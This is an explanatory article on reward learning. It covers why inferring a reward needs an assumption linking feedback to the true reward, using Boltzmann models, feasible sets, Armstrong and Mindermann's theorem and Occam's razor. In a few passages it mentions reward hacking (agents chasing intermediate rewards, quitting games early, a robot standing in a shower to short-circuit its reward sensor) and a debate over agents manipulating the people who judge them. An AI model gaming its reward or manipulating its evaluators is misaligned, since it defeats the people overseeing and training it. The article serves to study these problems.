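# Why reward learning needs an assumption linking feedback to the true reward

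## What reward learning is and how feedback splits into data and an assumption

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning for inferring what a person wants from evidence such as their actions, choices or corrections. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning when the evidence consists of demonstrations, and preference-based reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when it consists mostly of comparisons between pieces of behaviour. RLHF is the best known of these methods because developers use it to train large language models.

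All of these methods rely on an assumption about how the evidence depends on the person's wishes. Often the assumption is part of a formula and goes undiscussed. Changing it can make the same evidence yield a different reward function, sometimes the opposite one.

### Rewards, returns and policies

Take a household robot whose job is to carry a hot drink from the kitchen to a desk, through a room with a rug in the middle. At each moment the robot is in some situation (where it stands, how full the cup is) and takes some action (a step, a turn). A reward function for this job might give 10 points for arriving at the desk, take off 1 point for every step, since the drink cools, and take off a further 2 points for every step on the rug, since drinks spill. A route from kitchen to desk is a trajectory, meaning a sequence of situations and actions, and a short piece of one is a segment. The sum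 of the rewards along a trajectory is its return. (Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor before adding them up; the example ignores this.)

Suppose the straight way takes four steps, two of them on the rug, and the way round takes six steps on bare floor. The straight way has a return of 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 and the way round has a return of 10 − 6 = 4, so the robot should go round. If the rug penalty were half a point instead of 2 points, the straight way would have the higher return, 5 compared with 4. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation, and reinforcement learning is a trial-and-error search for the policy with the highest expected return. The search uses whatever reward function the designer supplies, so if the rug penalty is wrong, the robot will learn to do the wrong job well.

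The simplest reason for learning rewards instead of writing them is that few people could say what their own rug penalty is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that success is hard to define and measure in many applications. Even where a designer can define it, a single signal at the end often gives the learner too little information, so the designer adds smaller rewards along the way. These reward behaviour that usually accompanies success, and the learner may collect them without ever succeeding, which is known as reward hacking. The survey's examples include agents that chase intermediate rewards and never reach the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Similarly, if the drinks robot earns a point for each step towards the desk but loses none for steps back, it may keep moving back and forth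 without delivering the drink.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that people constantly reveal what they want, for instance when they push a robot away or switch it off in a panic. Learning a reward function from this evidence has an advantage over copying what people do, because the reward function can apply in new places. A rug penalty carries over to any flat with a rug, whereas a copied route is of little use in another flat. Learning from people still has limits. Kaufmann and colleagues record a debate about whether agents might exploit errors in human judgement, or manipulate the people who judge them.

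The unknown reward function that the learner tries to recover is the true reward, written r*. Some papers call it the target reward.

### Feedback as a pair

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a paper from January of that year, write each piece of feedback as a pair:

f = (D, A)

D is some data: what somebody observed, before any interpretation. A is an assumption that relates the data to r*, or a linking assumption for short. In a comparison, for example, D consists of two trajectories and a label, 1 or 2, for the one the person preferred. For A, researchers commonly take the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, under which the probability of the label 1 is

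P(label = 1) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories under r*. The person supplied the label. The formula came from the researcher.

Without A, Lazzati and Metelli argue, nobody can learn r* from D, because nobody knows what information D provides about r*. Suppose the owner of the flat carries her own cup to the desk and goes round the rug, while a camera records six positions on the floor. If she is protecting the rug, the rug penalty is high. If she always walks along the wall, the penalty could be high or low. If she is ironically showing the robot the silly detour it took yesterday, the penalty is low. The six positions don't favour any of these explanations. More footage would not solve the problem, since a theorem about human planners shows that the ambiguity remains even for someone who knows what a person would do in every possible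 situation.

The same data D can therefore be paired with different assumptions A. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of recorded drives by someone who aims to show how to drive safely. A researcher might assume that the driver is perfect, that the driver sometimes takes a worse action, or only that the driving comes within a fixed margin of the best possible. The choice depends on what the researcher knows about how the recordings were made.

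Spoken instructions show the same thing more simply. Jeon and colleagues consider the sentence "Do not go into the water". If a robot takes it literally, standing still satisfies it as well as any path that stays dry. If the robot instead assumes that the speaker chose this sentence from all those available, it can infer that the speaker wants it to move, because someone who wanted it to stay put would have said so. A robot that stands still has therefore obeyed the instruction under the first assumption but misunderstood it under the second, even though the words are the same.

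A linking assumption covers what options a person had and what each option means in robot behaviour, as well as how sensibly people choose. Jeon and colleagues separate these parts and illustrate them with an off switch that a person presses while the robot is moving. A reward function assigns numbers to robot behaviour, not to button presses, so the researcher must first decide what the options were (pressing or doing nothing) and what behaviour each one stands for. Jeon and colleagues let pressing stand for the trajectory so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing stand for the trajectory the robot was about to finish. The press then becomes a comparison between two trajectories, and the researcher can apply a rule about how people choose. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the set of options is unobserved, the researcher may get it wrong and infer a worse reward. If the person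 could also have nudged the robot's arm but pressed the switch anyway, the press carries information that the two-option version misses.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) say that inferring preferences from behaviour requires a behavioural model, their term for the assumption linking demonstrations to the true reward.

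In September 2025, Lazzati and Metelli removed the pair of data and assumption from the main text of their paper. The revision, retitled *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), defines feedback as something that relates a known quantity to the unknown r*. Examples are "this policy is optimal for r*", "the second trajectory has at least the return of the first", and "the reward of this action is 80% of the return of that trajectory". A recording on its own does not count, because it comes with no stated relation to r*. The new definition therefore makes the assumption part of the feedback.

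The substance has hardly changed, but the older notation makes it easier to hold the data fixed while varying the assumption. Lazzati and Metelli seem to have found this too. In an appendix on choosing a model, they return to the pair, with A renamed an "assertion", because it lets them reason about different feedback with the same known quantity.

### Constraints and likelihoods

A linking assumption usually takes one of two mathematical forms. The simpler one is a constraint that r* must satisfy given the data. All the reward functions that satisfy this constraint make up the feasible set.

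Suppose the learner knows every part of the owner's reward function except the rug penalty, p. The straight route has a return of 10 − 4 − 2p, or 6 − 2p, and the route round the rug has a return of 4. The owner walked round the rug. If we assume that she takes the route with the highest return, then 4 ≥ 6 − 2p, so p ≥ 1, and the feasible set contains every reward function with a rug penalty of at least 1 point.

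The learner combines several pieces of feedback by intersecting their feasible sets, keeping only the reward functions that lie in all of them. Suppose that in a second room, where the way round takes ten steps, the owner walks straight across the rug. The way round would have had a return of 0, so 6 − 2p ≥ 0 and p ≤ 3. Together the two walks leave penalties between 1 and 3. That range is enough to determine which way the robot should go in many rooms, but not in a room where the way round takes eight steps, because the better route there depends on whether p is above or below 2.

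The walks also don't reveal the reward for reaching the desk. Every route ends there, so the 10 points for arriving appear on both sides of each inequality and cancel. If the learner hadn't already known that number, it couldn't have worked it out by watching her choose between complete routes, however many choices it saw. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the same effect in a small grid world with a rug, some dirt and a goal. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal rules out the reward functions that favour walking on the rug, but gives no information about the value of the goal. A demonstration rules out more, because if the person picked the best of all possible paths, the rejected paths include some that never reach the goal, and the learner can also discard reward functions that make the goal bad.

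The other form is a likelihood, P(data | reward), which gives the probability of the data under each candidate reward function. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that better options are likelier but not certain:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here c is the option picked, r(c) is its value under the reward function r, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the options. The number β is the person's sensitivity. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they pick the best option more reliably. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula on the grounds that, among people whose choices fall short of the best by a given amount on average, it describes the one whose choices are otherwise as random as possible.

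Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into a posterior, an updated probability for each reward function:

P(r | c) = P(c | r) · P(r) / P(c)

P(r) is the prior, the probability of r before the observation, and P(c) is the probability of the observation averaged over all candidate rewards. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, their likelihoods multiply. The full posterior often takes too much computation for realistic problems, so many methods find only the single reward function that makes the data most probable. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as the standard approach in RLHF.

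The two forms, likelihoods and constraints, are closely related. As β grows without limit, Jeon and colleagues note, only the best options keep a noticeable chance of being chosen, and the likelihood becomes a constraint. A constraint amounts to a likelihood that is zero for every reward function outside the feasible set, and multiplying such likelihoods has the same effect as intersecting the sets. Collecting a lot of data can also turn a likelihood into a constraint. If a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 repeatedly chooses between the same two trajectories and picks the first 73% of the time, the difference in return must be the logarithm of 0.73/0.27, which is about 1. Lazzati and Metelli use this approach to fit the Bradley–Terry–Luce model into their feasible sets. Their framework has no prior over rewards and assumes only that r* lies in the feasible set.

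In practice, the forms differ most when people make mistakes. Suppose the owner's true rug penalty is 2, but one day, while on the phone, she walks straight across the rug in the first room. The constraint form then requires p ≤ 1, which permanently rules out the true value. A likelihood with moderate β would only make the true value somewhat less probable.

### Tea or coffee

In a minimal example, a person chooses once between tea and coffee and picks tea. The reward of tea minus the reward of coffee is either +1 (tea is better for this person) or −1 (coffee is better), with equal prior odds.

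First assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. If tea is better, the chance of picking it is e/(e + 1), or 0.73. If coffee is better, the chance of picking tea anyway is 1/(e + 1), or 0.27. Bayes' rule gives

P(tea is better | picked tea) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73.

The same sum works for any other account of how the person chooses.

| How the person chooses | Chance of picking tea if tea is better | Chance of picking tea if coffee is better | Probability that tea is better, after the pick |
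|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Always picks the better drink | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always picks the worse drink | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The observation is the same in every row, but the conclusion ranges from certainty that tea is better to certainty that it is worse. The assumption in the last row could hold for an ordinary person using a drinks machine with its two labels swapped. Smaller changes to the assumption also matter. If the person is still Boltzmann-rational, setting β to 2 raises the probability that tea is better to 0.88, while setting it to 0.1 lowers it to 0.52.

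More data can't always show which assumption is right. Suppose the person picks tea ten times in a row. The probability that tea is better rises to 0.99995 under the Boltzmann assumption and stays at 0.5 under the coin assumption. The ten picks are evidence against the coin, which would produce such a run about once in a thousand tries, compared with about once in fifty for the Boltzmann chooser. But no number of picks can distinguish someone who always picks the better drink from someone who always picks the worse one. Before anyone knows which drink is better, each has a one-in-two chance of picking tea all ten times, and the same picks imply opposite rewards depending on which kind of chooser made them.

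### Two separate difficulties

A learner cannot identify the true reward r* without an assumption linking feedback to it. Even with such an assumption, several reward functions may fit the feedback, a problem called partial identifiability. The two problems are easy to confuse because both leave the learner unable to identify r*, but *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists them as distinct reasons why inferring a reward from behaviour is hard.

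Partial identifiability does not go away with more data of the same kind. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several reward functions often fit equally well even when the data are infinite. This is sometimes harmless. For example, doubling every number in the robot's reward function does not change the best route. But Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied agents that discount the future at an uneven rate, such as people who give special weight to the present, and found that inverse reinforcement learning cannot in general infer enough about such an agent's reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

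A learner with an assumption can still limit the error that ambiguity causes. Lazzati and Metelli describe a driver who is late and does 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. Two reward functions fit this behavior. Under one the driver always goes fast, and under the other only when late. Suppose the learner must predict the driver's speed on a day with time to spare. If it picks one of the two reward functions at random, it may be wrong by 50 km/h. If it predicts 75 km/h, it can be wrong by at most 25, even though neither reward function gives that answer. Better still, someone could observe the driver on such a day to find out which reward function fits.

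Each of those moves assumes that the driver's speed reflects what the driver wants. Without that assumption, the driver might equally be a stunt performer or an instructor showing a class what not to do. Every reward function would be possible again, not just the two candidates, and a recording from the free day would need its own interpretation.

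## A fully known human policy: why behaviour alone cannot reveal the reward

Suppose someone filmed that driver on free days and late days, in snow and in heavy traffic, until they could predict everything the driver would do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave a two-line proof that even a learner with this much knowledge cannot work out what a person wants unless it also assumes something about how the person turns wants into actions. They then argued that favouring simple explanations, the usual remedy for such problems, doesn't help here, though one step of this longer argument is a conjecture.

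### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

The environment in their problem consists of situations, actions, and the probabilities of moving from one situation to the next. It contains no reward function. A person acts in it according to a policy π and has a reward function R, whose values lie between −1 and 1. The planner p connects the two. It is a map that takes in a reward function and puts out a policy:

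p(R) = π

The planner describes how a person's reward function leads to their behaviour, including the effects of skill, habit, false beliefs and bias. A perfectly rational planner turns each reward function into the policy with the highest expected return. Someone who always picks the drink they like less also has a planner, but it leads them to act against their reward function.

The learner knows the human policy π and the environment completely. It can already predict every action, so watching the person for longer would teach it nothing. Its task is to find the planner p and the reward function R that produced π. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair (p, R) compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. Here, π is the most complete behavioural data anyone could collect, and p is the linking assumption.

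### Any reward function fits any policy

Their Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.

For the proof, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

The result doesn't depend on using a planner that ignores its input, which is hardly planning. Let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 point for doing what π does and 0 points for anything else. A perfectly rational planner turns R_π into π, because only π collects a point at every step. We can change this planner so that it treats R as R_π and R_π as R. The changed planner satisfies p(R) = π and still responds rationally to every other reward function, so a person who planned this way would be sensible apart from this one very odd confusion.

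The second half of the theorem follows directly from the definitions. If a planner can produce π, then some reward function makes it do so. The theorem therefore implies that knowing π rules out no reward functions, and rules out only the planners that cannot produce π.

The competing explanations can also be ordinary. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and must call or fold against Bob, who has been betting very confidently. If she calls, the better hand takes the money. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, so on the cards alone she will almost certainly win. She calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win a big pot, and be going by his manner, which suggests that he has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, but each leads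 to the call when paired with a believable way of thinking.

### Why further evidence doesn't settle it

The formal learner would gain no new information from watching Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. It already has her full policy, which specifies what she would do in that situation. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this test would probably work on a human Alice, but they attribute that to the many assumptions people already make about one another. An observer would assume, for example, that Alice believes what she has seen and isn't trying to lose both kinds of hand, whereas the formal learner has no such assumptions.

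Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post on preference learning, gives the example of an AI that asks a guard about human preferences. The guard, who may be a truth-teller or a liar, answers "cake". Either the guard is a truth-teller and humans prefer cake, or the guard is a liar and humans prefer death. The AI has ruled out two of the four combinations and learned how the guard's honesty is connected to human preferences, but it knows no more than before about whether humans prefer cake.

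Even looking inside a person may not reveal what they want. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent whose whole program fits in a sentence. It presses one button repeatedly, switches to a second button when an outsider presses a third, and switches back when the outsider presses the third again. The agent might want to press the first button, in which case the outsider's intervention resembles coercive brain surgery. It might want to press the second, in which case the intervention frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or the intervention might change what it enjoys. The program does not determine which of these is true.

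Alice's case is more encouraging. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two programs for her. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Although both programs make the same call, anyone who could read Alice's program would know which one she was running. But they would have to trust that the variable named after the cards represents the cards, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. Internal evidence goes beyond the policy, so Theorem 1 doesn't cover it, but it still needs an assumption to connect it to the reward.

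A learner that uses probabilities has the same difficulty. To apply Bayes' rule it needs the likelihood of the policy under each reward function, which is a sum over all planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The first factor is 1 if p(R) = π and 0 otherwise, so the learner can compute it. The second factor is the prior probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the likelihood is undefined without this prior, and the learner can't infer it from the policy. Each row of the table about tea and coffee used a prior that gave all the probability to a single planner.

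### What the ambiguity can cost

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless, such as whether every reward has been doubled, or has had the same constant added when all trajectories have the same number of steps. A second kind matters but shrinks with more data, as the range of possible rug penalties did when the owner crossed a second room. Armstrong and Mindermann take both kinds from earlier work by Amin and Singh and add a third, which comes from not knowing the planner. Observing more rooms doesn't reduce this third kind, which leaves even the sign of the reward unknown. With the negative of its proper reward function, the drinks robot would earn 3 points for every step on the rug and lose 10 for arriving, so it would pace up and down on the rug for ever.

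There is a limit to how well the learner can protect itself by choosing a cautious policy that tries to do reasonably well under every reward function. Regret is how far a policy's value falls below the highest value possible. For any policy the learner might follow and any reward function R, let M be the highest value that any policy can earn under R, m the lowest, and V the value that the learner's policy earns.

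If R is the true reward, the learner's regret is M − V. If −R is the true reward, all the values change sign: the best attainable value is −m, the learner earns −V, and its regret is V − m. These two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them must be (M − m)/2 or more. And M − m is exactly what the worst possible policy loses under R. Choosing the R with the widest gap between M and m gives

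max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over R and π′ of Regret(π′, R).

So whatever the learner does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible regret, and by Theorem 1 the person's behaviour can't rule that reward function out.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves the bound for agents whose reward signal may be faulty. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reading from its reward sensor whenever it stands in the shower, possibly because the water short-circuits the sensor. The robot could distrust that reading and bake cakes instead, but if any reading might be wrong, the cake reading could be the faulty one and the shower reading correct. The paper's positive results all assume some limit on the faults, for instance that the readings are reliable in the laboratory where the designers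 built the robot.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the planner distorts a person's wishes into behaviour much as the wet sensor distorts the reward into a reading. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted their paper, thought the step from the sensor to the planner was so short that the paper should play down the bound and concentrate on simplicity.

In the worst case, a learner loses at least half of what it could lose, and often more. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states, where the agent is rewarded for being in one of them but doesn't know which. It can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value. If there are ten rooms, a robot spends at most a tenth of its time in the room it visits least. If the true reward is +1 in that room and −1 in all the others,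 the robot loses at least nine tenths of what it could lose. A learner that picks one compatible reward function and maximises it can lose all of it, since that function may be the exact opposite of r*.

These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, including absurd ones. A learner that assigned very low probability to most of these functions could expect to do much better, but it would have to get those probabilities from somewhere other than π.

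### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three compatible pairs that nobody would accept as an account of a human being, and call them degenerate. A small example illustrates all three. A woman at a drinks machine with two buttons always presses tea. There is one situation and two actions, so a reward function is just two numbers, one for each button.

| Planner | How the planner picks a button | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What a machine maximising this reward would press |
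|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Tea, whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either button, since both are worth the same |
| Greedy | The button with the higher immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-greedy | The button with the lower immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |

All three pairs predict her behaviour perfectly. The greedy pair is much less plausible when the policy covers a whole life than in this example, where it seems sensible to infer from her pressing tea that she likes it. Its reward function, R_π, gives a point for every action in her policy, so if she loses her keys once a week, she gets a point each time. A machine that maximised R_π on her behalf would repeat all her mistakes. One that maximised the anti-greedy pair's reward function, −R_π, would respond to every situation with something she would never do, and one with zero reward would have no reason to help her.

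### Whether simplicity can pick out the right pair

Data often fit more than one explanation. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph, and people choose a simple one. It seems reasonable to hope that this preference for simplicity, known as Occam's razor, would also rule out the degenerate pairs.

Armstrong and Mindermann make this idea precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A string of a million nines is simple by this measure because a short loop can print it. A learner that follows Occam's razor initially gives more probability to pairs with shorter programs, typically halving the probability for each extra bit.

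Let K be the length of the program for the simplest compatible pair. A slightly longer program can apply that pair's planner to its reward function to get π. A few more instructions then turn π into "the planner that always returns π" and add a reward of zero, which makes the indifferent pair. Similar instructions make the other two. If the extra instructions have length c, each degenerate pair has a complexity of at most K + c, and at least K because K is the minimum. For example, if the simplest pair takes a million bits and the extra instructions take 200, all three degenerate pairs have complexities between 1,000,000 and 1,000,200 bits.

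The same method applies to reversed rewards. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Adding two minus signs turns the pair (p, R) into (−p, −R), and adding two more turns it back, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c. If a reasonable account of a person fits her behaviour, then so does an account in which she wants the exact opposite and fails to get it to the same degree that she succeeds in the first. The second account fits equally well and is about as simple.

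Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results assuming that the programming language can express these operations briefly. They need this assumption because program length depends on the language, and someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is the one-character program "0" and every other pair is enormously long. Ordinary languages satisfy the assumption, since finding the largest number in a list or reversing a sign takes very little code.

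"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" conjectures, but does not prove, that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and gives three reasons. The first is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every such bias in every situation, while in a degenerate pair the bias is zero everywhere or the same everywhere.

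The second reason is that people disagree about what counts as a bias. American and Indian observers explain the same behaviour differently, and the order of questions can change what one person says about their own values. Choosing any particular pair therefore means settling many questions that knowing the policy does not resolve. Finally, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

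The same NIPS reviewer complained that the paper did not justify its strong assumption that the biases remain complex even for someone who already has the policy. The reviewer later found the authors' reply convincing.

Other measures of complexity don't obviously do better. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalise the greedy pair, because its planner has to run the policy once for each available action. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to rewrite the program to remove this extra running time, and the indifferent pair never had it. Looking only for a simple reward function favours the zero reward, and looking only for a simple planner favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest. Rohin Shah is more cautious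 in a note introducing Armstrong's post, saying that the proof there is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and taking it only as a suggestion that machine-learning researchers' methods for favouring simple models would also fail.

### The comparison with physics

A serious objection is that the same reasoning seems to defeat Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain events by laws acting on initial conditions. One corresponding degenerate explanation has laws that list everything that ever happens, with empty initial conditions. The other has initial conditions that already contain everything, with laws that do nothing. Both can use the shortest program for the whole history of the universe, so they are at most slightly longer than that program. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics, even though the real laws are also complicated and physicists have also searched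 for a long time without finishing.

The objection also exposes a gap in the reasons for the conjecture. They show that a reasonable pair is complex, but the policy is complex too, so the conjecture depends on whether the shortest program for the policy computes the policy from a reasonable pair. If people act by pursuing wants through flawed planning, the shortest description of what they do might be a description of those wants and flaws. The reasonable pair would then be the simplest, and the descriptions of the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would contain the reasonable pair's description.

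If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, a pair that is 20 bits longer than another is about a million times less likely. A degenerate pair can therefore be close to the minimum length and still be far less likely than a shorter pair.

However, the comparison fails because the two splits serve different purposes. Someone who only wants predictions can use any compatible pair, just as they can use any combination of laws and conditions that gives the right events. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* points out that we may attribute preferences to people in order to predict them or in order to satisfy them, and that a good choice for one purpose may be a bad one for the other.

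Physicists do need the split when they ask what would have happened under different conditions. They can test whether they have made it correctly, because the same laws apply under many different conditions and experimenters can set up new ones. But nobody can give Alice a different reward function and see what policy her planner produces. Paying her to fold would only change her situation, and her policy already specifies what she would do in the new one.

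People may also have nothing in their heads that corresponds to a reward function. The shortest program for someone's policy might describe a brain with many interacting parts. Researchers would then have to decide which parts count as what the person wants and which count as obstacles to getting it, because the program's length wouldn't settle that.

The conjecture therefore remains open, and the reasons given for it are weaker than they appear. If it is false, simplicity might well eliminate the three degenerate pairs. The result about reversed rewards holds either way, because code that finds the largest number is no longer than code that finds the smallest. The sign of a reward determines whether a machine helps someone or does the opposite of what they want, whereas physicists could call electrons positive and protons negative without changing any prediction.

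### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that no amount of observation could establish. People must already share some of these assumptions, because the theorem also applies to human observers, yet people constantly judge what others want and where others are being irrational, and they often agree.

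It is less clear how many such assumptions a learner would need. In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader argues that a single morning's behaviour is enough to reject the strangest reward functions. The reader picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich, when self-stabbing was also possible. According to the anti-rational explanation, the reader wanted the stabbing. Armstrong replies that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but a great many others are simpler than the right one, and excluding them all would amount to writing the right one by hand.

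The reader has a point, because one general rule can exclude a huge number of reward functions. For example, the rule that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random would exclude the reversed rewards in most of everyday life. But such rules can be wrong. Another commenter asks what would follow if human actions, for reasons nobody yet understands, were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A machine that relied on the rule would infer that people want that future.

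Armstrong and Mindermann see their theorem as an instance of David Hume's is-ought problem, which is that statements about what is the case never imply, on their own, a statement about what ought to be. Here the policy is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". The comparison is a little loose, because the statement that Alice wants money is about Alice, not about what anyone should do, and many people would count it as an ordinary fact. The comparison works better for the planner. Calling one of Alice's actions a mistake means that she should have acted differently, given what she wants, and the learner can't find her reward function without deciding which of her actions were mistakes.

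Philosophers of language faced a similar problem decades earlier. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Donald Davidson considers how an interpreter could understand a speaker of an unknown language without knowing in advance what the speaker believes, and concludes that the interpreter must work out meanings and beliefs together. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, comes even closer to the reward learning problem by asking how to find a man's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words, given every physical fact about him. Lewis calls the man Karl and relies on principles taken from common sense. The Rationalization Principle requires the interpreter to credit Karl with beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does, which restricts the planner. The Principle of Charity requires Karl's beliefs and desires to be roughly those we would have had after a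 life like his, with some allowance for acquired tastes, which restricts the reward function. But for Lewis these principles help to define what a desire is, so if they and the physical facts do not settle a question about Karl's desires, it has no answer. By contrast, Armstrong and Mindermann's learner can be wrong about a reward function that really is the person's own. Charity also depends on who applies it, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson observe in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, because three charitable interpreters with different desires and beliefs of their own would interpret the same person in three different ways.

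### Prediction without a reward

Theorem 1 does not limit how well a learner can predict what people will do, because every compatible pair gives the same predictions. A learner can just as well skip the pair and learn the policy directly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how imitation learning recovers a person's decision rule from enough records of situations and the actions taken in them, without assuming that any of the actions were good. Some economic models likewise only summarise behaviour, while others infer preferences by assuming that people are rational.

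Economists accept the stronger assumption because they often want to know about circumstances nobody has yet experienced. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and the rate has varied too little for past changes to show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust report that Gillingham and colleagues inferred Danish drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and calculated what would happen under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

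A complete policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense would have made part of that calculation unnecessary. It would include what every Dane would buy under every possible tax, so an economist could calculate the sales, revenue and emissions without inferring any preferences. To judge whether the Danes would be better off, the economist would still need an assumption about how their purchases relate to what they want.

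The same applies to a machine that is meant to outperform the people it learns from. A navigation system that only copied drivers would copy their wrong turns. According to Rawat and Rust, Google instead used 110 million trips to estimate a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. To infer preferences from those trips, the engineers had to assume that travellers' route choices reflect what they want from a journey. This is plausible for everyday travel, since people know their own roads and lose time when they choose badly. But the trips alone couldn't have established it, because they are equally consistent with travellers who were trying to arrive late and failing.

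## Demonstrations read as optimal, noisy, biased or instructive behaviour

Researchers choose between several believable accounts of how people behave, leaving out implausible ones, such as that travellers are trying to arrive late. Even the believable accounts give different rewards for the same demonstrations.

The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator acts optimally. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. Because there were so many, they added a rule of thumb that favours reward functions under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by a wide margin. Later researchers also learned from demonstrations but changed the assumption of optimality.

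### Optimal, nearly optimal, or optimal with a bonus

Suppose a learner has watched someone for long enough to know her policy π. Let J(π, r) be the expected return of π under the reward function r, and let J*(r) be the highest expected return that any policy can reach. Lazzati and Metelli list three conditions that researchers use to decide whether r fits:

| Assumption about the demonstrator | Reward functions in the feasible set |
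|---|---|
| Optimal | J(π, r) = J*(r) |
| Within a margin t of optimal | J(π, r) ≥ J*(r) − t |
| Optimal for reward plus an entropy bonus | no policy has a higher J + λH than π |

H is the entropy of a policy summed along the trajectory, and it measures how unpredictable the policy's choices are. It is zero for someone who always does the same thing. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduced the third assumption. Under this assumption, a person is Boltzmann-rational at every step. The weight λ is the inverse of the sensitivity β, so a large λ means erratic choices.

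In the earlier room example, crossing the rug has a return of 6 − 2p, going round it has a return of 4, and only the rug penalty p is unknown. This time the learner watches the owner make the trip hundreds of times. The owner goes round the rug on three-quarters of the trips and crosses it on the rest.

If she is optimal, both routes must be equally good, since she uses both. Then 6 − 2p = 4, so the penalty p is exactly 1.

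If she is within 0.75 points of optimal, the penalty p can be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5. Her average return is ¾ × 4 + ¼ × (6 − 2p), or 4.5 − 0.5p. When p is above 1, the best possible return is 4 and she falls short by 0.5(p − 1), which is at most 0.75 if p is no more than 2.5. When p is below 1, the best is 6 − 2p and she falls short by 1.5(1 − p), which is at most 0.75 if p is at least 0.5.

If she is optimal with an entropy bonus and chooses her route at the start, the odds of going round are exp((2p − 2)/λ) to 1. The actual odds are 3 to 1, so p = 1 + 0.55λ. The penalty is 1.55 if λ = 1 and 2.10 if λ = 2. In the room where the way round takes eight steps, a robot should cross the rug if the penalty is 1.55 and go round if it is 2.10.

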